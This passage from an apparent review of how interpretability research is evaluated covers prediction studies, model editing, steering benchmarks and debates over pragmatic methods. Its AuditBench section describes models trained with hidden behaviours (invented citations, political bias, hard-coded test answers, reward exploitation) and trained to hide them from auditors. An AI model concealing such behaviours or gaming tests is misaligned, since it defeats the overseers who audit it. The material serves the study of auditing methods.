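One of the conditions shows how much this matters. GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions that GPT-4 had also written. With explanations that GPT-4 gave after answering, the results were:

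| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions the judge answered | 74.5% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 83.5% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy counting refusals as wrong | 62.2% | 80.7% |

The reported gain is 18.5 points. If the judge had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from about 75% to 85%, a gain of only 10 points. On altered questions written by GPT-4, people's accuracy rose from 46% to 47%.

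The judges were also poor at predicting what people would say. GPT-3.5 gave the same yes/no answer as the human participants about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, agreement was 35% without explanations and 30% with them. For this task, the judges' results are not a good guide to how much an explanation would help a person.

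The participants also wrote a sentence or two explaining each guess, which takes little time and helps show why explanations succeed or fail. People did well when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. One explanation misled a participant by comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

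### Teaching people what a model has learned

Another test of understanding is whether people can use what they learned to do the task better themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. All four improved at solving positions that illustrated the concepts.

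This is encouraging because the participants were already among the best players in the world, so ordinary instruction could have added little. But four people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit. To separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of practice, a larger study could give another group equally difficult positions that don't illustrate the concepts. It could also test both groups on positions where the concept applies but the board looks different, since a player might have learned to recognise a type of position without understanding the concept.

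The grandmasters' better play is evidence that the extracted concept contains something people can learn and use, which matters most if the purpose of interpretability is to learn from models. It doesn't show that the grandmasters could predict AlphaZero's moves or say how the network computes the concept.

### The missing study of circuits

A brief search of preprints found no controlled study that gave two groups of people the same examples but only one group a circuit or attribution graph, though the search may have missed one. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) comes closest. It presents a web application that shows three kinds of analysis of a 7-billion-parameter language model, including a circuit trace, each with a description written by another language model.

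Eighteen computer science students used the system for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each analysis. Novices averaged 95%, and the most experienced users 100%. Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and conclude from this that the system reduced barriers to comprehension. But every participant had the explanations, and scores this high leave little room for a difference. The measured correlation was 0.30, which with 18 people is compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one.

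The interviews are more informative. Participants often found the main circuit graph overwhelming and relied on the person running the session for context. A study that leaves people alone with a graph might therefore find no benefit even if the graph is accurate.

The descriptions also need checking before a study begins. Eidt and Feldhus's automated checker approved 96% to 98% of the claims about circuits, but it accepted one claim about the model's early layers partly because the claim matched a "well-established general principle". Participants should get an explanation that has already passed tests on the model being studied. Otherwise, a failure could just mean that the explanation was wrong.

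The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would suit a first controlled study, because several versions of the explanation already exist. Participants could be students who know how transformers work but haven't read the original paper. Each would join one of three groups at random:

- **Component list:** the names of the 26 heads.
- **List with roles:** the same heads, sorted into seven groups with a role claim for each.
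- **Full account:** the heads and roles, plus the three-step algorithm and how the groups pass information to each other.

Everyone would first see the same example sentences with the model's answers and make predictions from those alone. Each group would then get its explanation, study it for the same length of time, and predict a new set of cases. Practice would affect all three groups, so the researchers could compare how much each improved.

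Ordinary IOI sentences would be too easy, since the model nearly always prefers the right name. Questions about interventions would be better. These four use results that Wang and colleagues have already published, for sentences where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" is repeated:

| Change to the model | Name it then prefers on average | Version that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Insert S-inhibition outputs from sentences with the names' positions swapped | John | Full account |
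| Insert S-inhibition outputs from sentences with random names in the original positions | Mary | Full account |
| Knock out the three name movers | Mary | List with roles, full account |
| Knock out every MLP layer after the first | John | None |

The MLP question tests for overconfidence. The circuit contains only attention heads, so someone who trusts the full account may expect the model to work without its later MLP layers. If the full-account group does worse on such questions than the group with the bare list, the explanation has misled them about what it covers. A real study would need a larger pool of questions, with each name as the answer about half the time.

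The two most important comparisons are between the list with and without roles, and between the roles with and without the algorithm. Testing each at a 2.5% threshold keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%, but raises the requirement from 353 to about 428 independent judgements per group. With 20 questions per person and ρ = 0.1, that means 63 people per group, or 189 in total. Paying them $15 an hour, as Hase and Bansal did, for 45-minute sessions would cost about $2,100 before any exclusions.

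The researchers should also include some ordinary questions that ask people to predict the model's answers to new sentences, such as ones with an extra mention of a name, and score them separately. The full account might help people predict the effects of interventions but not these answers. It would then be useful to someone who plans to modify the model, but much less useful to someone who only wants to know what it will say.

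## Test whether the explanation helps with a practical decision

An explanation can improve people's predictions without changing their decisions, such as which part of a model an engineer edits or whether an auditor approves the model. If someone would have made the same decision without the explanation, it was of no practical use to them, even if it is true.

### Actionability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it leads to. They call research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety, so using one circuit to find another doesn't count. They define an action as a decision that someone would not have made without the insight.

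Research is more actionable the more precisely it specifies an action (concreteness) and the more evidence there is that the action works (validation). "The S-inhibition heads might help us reduce wrong names" would score low on both. "Increase the output of head 8.10 by 20%" (an invented recommendation) is concrete, but someone would still need to validate it by measuring the model's errors before and after the change.

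Orgad and colleagues complain that circuit discovery gives developers who are debugging a failure information like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", when they need something more specific and legible. That fairly describes a bare list of edges. It is less fair to the IOI account, which describes what information passes between the heads, though Wang and colleagues did not use that account to repair anything.

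The paper ends with a checklist for researchers:

1. Choose a specific problem that the research should eventually help to solve.
2. Identify who will use the result.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Where possible, carry out the action and measure its effects.
5. Test it in realistic settings, with large models and real data.
6. Check that it beats standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact, and gives its audience an explanation they can use.

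Comparing with baselines is the hardest part, because researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues call this "grading on a curve".

Orgad and colleagues consider three objections. One is that interpretability is a basic science. David Bau, for example, defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. They accept that not every project has to be actionable at once, but say the field will have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings enable.

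Other critics think safety is the only goal that should count, and some worry that interpretability could also make dangerous models more capable. Orgad and colleagues prefer a broader standard that includes performance, but that does little to answer this worry, since critics who share it would count some performance gains as harm.

The remaining objection is that actionability may be out of reach. Developers want decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack it. They reply that the field is young, that it already has some successes, and that researchers can persuade sceptics by including baselines from outside interpretability. This is good advice, but it is risky for the field because interpretability methods have often done worse than those baselines.

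### Does the location show where to edit?

If an engineer wants to replace a fact that a model has learned, it seems sensible to find where the model stores the fact and make the change there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle", which is 0.923 in their example.
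2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original MLP outputs at one token in a few neighbouring layers, and record how much of the probability returns.

tracing effect = (p restored − p noisy) / (p original − p noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.462, for example, the tracing effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

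Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model, completed correctly. They replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, a method that makes a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. They edited nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase.

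Tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the last layer's poor results, and tracing had little variation left to explain. But this is nearly as damaging for the engineer, because it hardly matters where the fact is if almost any layer will do.

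Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five, and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average. That left room for tracing to explain much more, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It was most closely related to success in a task they had designed to resemble it, where the edit makes the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, but few engineers would want to make such an edit.

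They suggest this is because every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Tracing shows where information about a fact appears during a run, but an engineer needs to know where a change would have the most effect.

Tracing did help in a coarser way, by drawing attention to MLP layers at the last token of the subject. ROME works better when it targets that token than when it targets others. The study covered only short English statements of fact in two older models, and the researchers knew where the components were but not what they do. The results are strong evidence against using a fact's tracing effects to pick a layer to edit, but they have much less bearing on whether a tested algorithm-level account could help someone design an edit.

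### A successful edit can come from the wrong place

A successful edit is also weak evidence of where a behaviour is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that edits to several different heads worked equally well. Their experiments show how a control can hide this problem.

Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier study of truthfulness with Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They used probes to pick out the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Following the earlier method, they then added a fixed vector to each head's output, based on the difference between its average activations for true and false answers, and the model's answers became more truthful. They did the same at 16 random heads, repeated this with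 16 different random sets, and got much worse results (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Many reviewers would have accepted this as proof that the original heads were special.

The control was unfair because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and how to edit them. A head that the probe had rejected was also likely to get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The best edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads, but the best edit at random heads was often just as good.

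The search succeeded at five of 24 single heads chosen at random, and none of the five had scored well with the probe. An engineer who tried heads at random would therefore need about five attempts on average (24/5 = 4.8), so knowing exactly which heads work would save only about four searches.

This result covers one behaviour in one model, and the heads chosen by the probe kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, it shows that a successful edit at one location is little evidence until someone has tried equally hard to find one at other locations. The evidence would be much stronger if the best edit worked at one location and failed at all the others.

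### A fair test of a repair

Suppose an engineer wants to reduce GPT-2 small's mistakes on IOI sentences that repeat both names. The algorithm-level account suggests editing the S-inhibition heads, because they may be turning the name movers away from both names. The engineer could compare that edit with the alternatives, using the same training sentences and the same amount of tuning for each. The first row below uses Wang and colleagues' error rates, and I have invented the rest:

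| Repair | Errors when both names repeat | Errors on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| Best edit to the four S-inhibition heads | 9% | 0.8% |
| Best edit to four random heads, averaged over 20 sets | 10% | 0.9% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 6% | 0.7% |

These results show that the repair works but that the explanation contributed almost nothing to its success. If the random edits had left errors at 20%, the explanation would have helped the engineer choose where to edit. Fine-tuning might still be the better repair, unless it did more damage to the model's other abilities, so the engineer should also compare the repaired models on unrelated text.

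### Looking for hidden behaviour

The engineer in this example knows what is wrong with the model, but auditors often don't. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model was scored. The teams' success rate alone doesn't show how much any particular tool helped. People also can't replay a game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare many tools.

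Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from conversations demonstrating it. They then trained all the models not to confess. Some models only learned to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while others also received examples of confessions to avoid.

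The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had at most one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The three best tools did not look inside the model. In each case, a helper model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent:

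- Giving the model raw text to continue, without the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Having it write the user's messages raised success to 53.2%.
- Making it start its answers with chosen words raised success to 51.6%.

The five interpretability tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two ways of steering activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

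| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | With confessions to avoid | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | With confessions to avoid | −3.8 points |

Averaged over all four rows, the tools made almost no difference. This is largely because one of them, a form of steering meant to make the model more honest, lowered success to 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The reported averages imply that the other four tools added an average of about 3 points, compared with at least 16 for each of the three best tools.

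Interpretability tools sometimes helped a lot in individual cases. One model argued against AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. But it also succeeded in 15 runs without access to the model's internals, when the helper model chose how the answers began. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, none of the interpretability tools helped. On two of the models, the agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it could see user messages written by the models, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

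Activation oracles did not help predictors in CHIVE, but they were among the more useful interpretability tools here. This may be because an auditor can follow up a vague hint by questioning the model, while CHIVE's predictors could not run experiments.

Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. The agent here was Haiku, a small model, so a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

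On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and on examples of confessions to avoid, no tool added more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which type of training produces models most like a future model that hides something. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may make them easier to find than behaviours that develop during ordinary training. As in CHIVE, none of the tools supplied a circuit with tested claims about its components' roles.

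### Steering compared with prompting

Steering is another practical use of interpretability. A developer who has found a feature for a concept can amplify that feature to make the model write about the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with prompting and fine-tuning, using 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2 2B and two in Gemma-2 9B.

A language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

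score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent, relevant response that only partly includes the concept scores 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. A response that repeats the concept and ignores the instruction scores 0. Wu and colleagues also tested whether most of the methods could detect the concept in a text:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.615 | – |
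| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by detection on labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting beat every other method at steering. The probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, so a method that finds a concept well may still control it poorly. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

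Wu and colleagues attribute the autoencoder's results partly to poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore labelled features in Gemma-2 9B by matching each feature's activity to the tags that users had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, and kept only the best matches. Features from several forums then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. This shows that well-labelled features can steer a model but, because of the selection, not that a typical feature will.

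Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders as a scientific tool, but it won't persuade a developer who can get the same result by prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, and describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model that is more useful for checking a feature's label than in a product.

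### Usefulness and explanation can come apart

Wang and Veitch made Alpaca's answers more truthful by editing randomly chosen heads, but nobody knows what those heads normally do. The edits would score well on concreteness and validation, yet they explain nothing. A practical test measures only one of the four standards for an explanation, which is whether it supports a decision.

A true explanation may also have no practical use when researchers first find it. Orgad and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which help transformers learn from examples in the prompt. Older state-space models, a different type of network, lacked an equivalent mechanism, and this influenced the design of Mamba, a newer state-space model. A reviewer who had judged the first work on induction heads by its practical use at the time might have rejected it.

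*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, warns that focusing on usefulness will select the wrong research. Interpretability methods take extra work, but reviewers compare them with prompting and similar methods that don't, so the research that survives is whatever beats those baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. This is a danger if usefulness is the only criterion, but researchers can easily avoid it by reporting separately whether an explanation passes its tests and whether it is useful. A paper could report that its account of a circuit passed the intervention tests but did not help with the repair, and readers would learn something from both results.

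A repair can still provide evidence about an explanation if the explanation predicts more than that the repair will succeed. For example, holding the name movers' attention fixed should undo a repair to the S-inhibition heads. An engineer who checks this learns whether the repair works for the reason the explanation gives, which matters if the model later changes.

### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

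Researchers disagree about how much practical tests should determine what they work on. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now recommends choosing a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends designing more complex methods only when these fail. The team still supports research driven by curiosity, but wants researchers to limit the time they spend exploring and then validate what they find on a proxy task.

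In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports this with Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that someone was testing it, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarises him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Leo Gao replies in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that such reports are "greatly exaggerated". His goal is to understand fully how neural networks work. He cites as progress that circuits are becoming simpler and more rigorously faithful, including those in his own team's work on sparse circuits. One reason he gives for trying to understand a model, even though less ambitious work is useful sooner, is that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is really going on.

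A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that people can almost never predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what mechanics and evolution would change. This is a good argument for funding some research without a planned use, but a weaker one for any particular project, because we remember Newton and have forgotten most of the people whose theories led nowhere.

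The results on editing, auditing and steering support Nanda's advice to try simple methods first. They don't refute Gao, because nobody in those studies was given a full explanation of the model. Finding simpler and more faithful circuits doesn't show that his programme is succeeding either, because a circuit can be simple and faithful and still be one of many competing explanations.

Both sides could test Gao's claim that understanding makes it easier to work out what is going on. Researchers could plant faults in a model small enough to explain in detail, then ask two groups of engineers to find and fix the faults. Both groups would have the model, its training data and the usual tools, but only one would have the explanation. If Gao is right, the group with the explanation should find the causes sooner, with the biggest lead on faults that chatting with the model doesn't reveal. The researchers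 would also have to measure how long the explanation took to produce and count how many different faults it helped with before the model changed.
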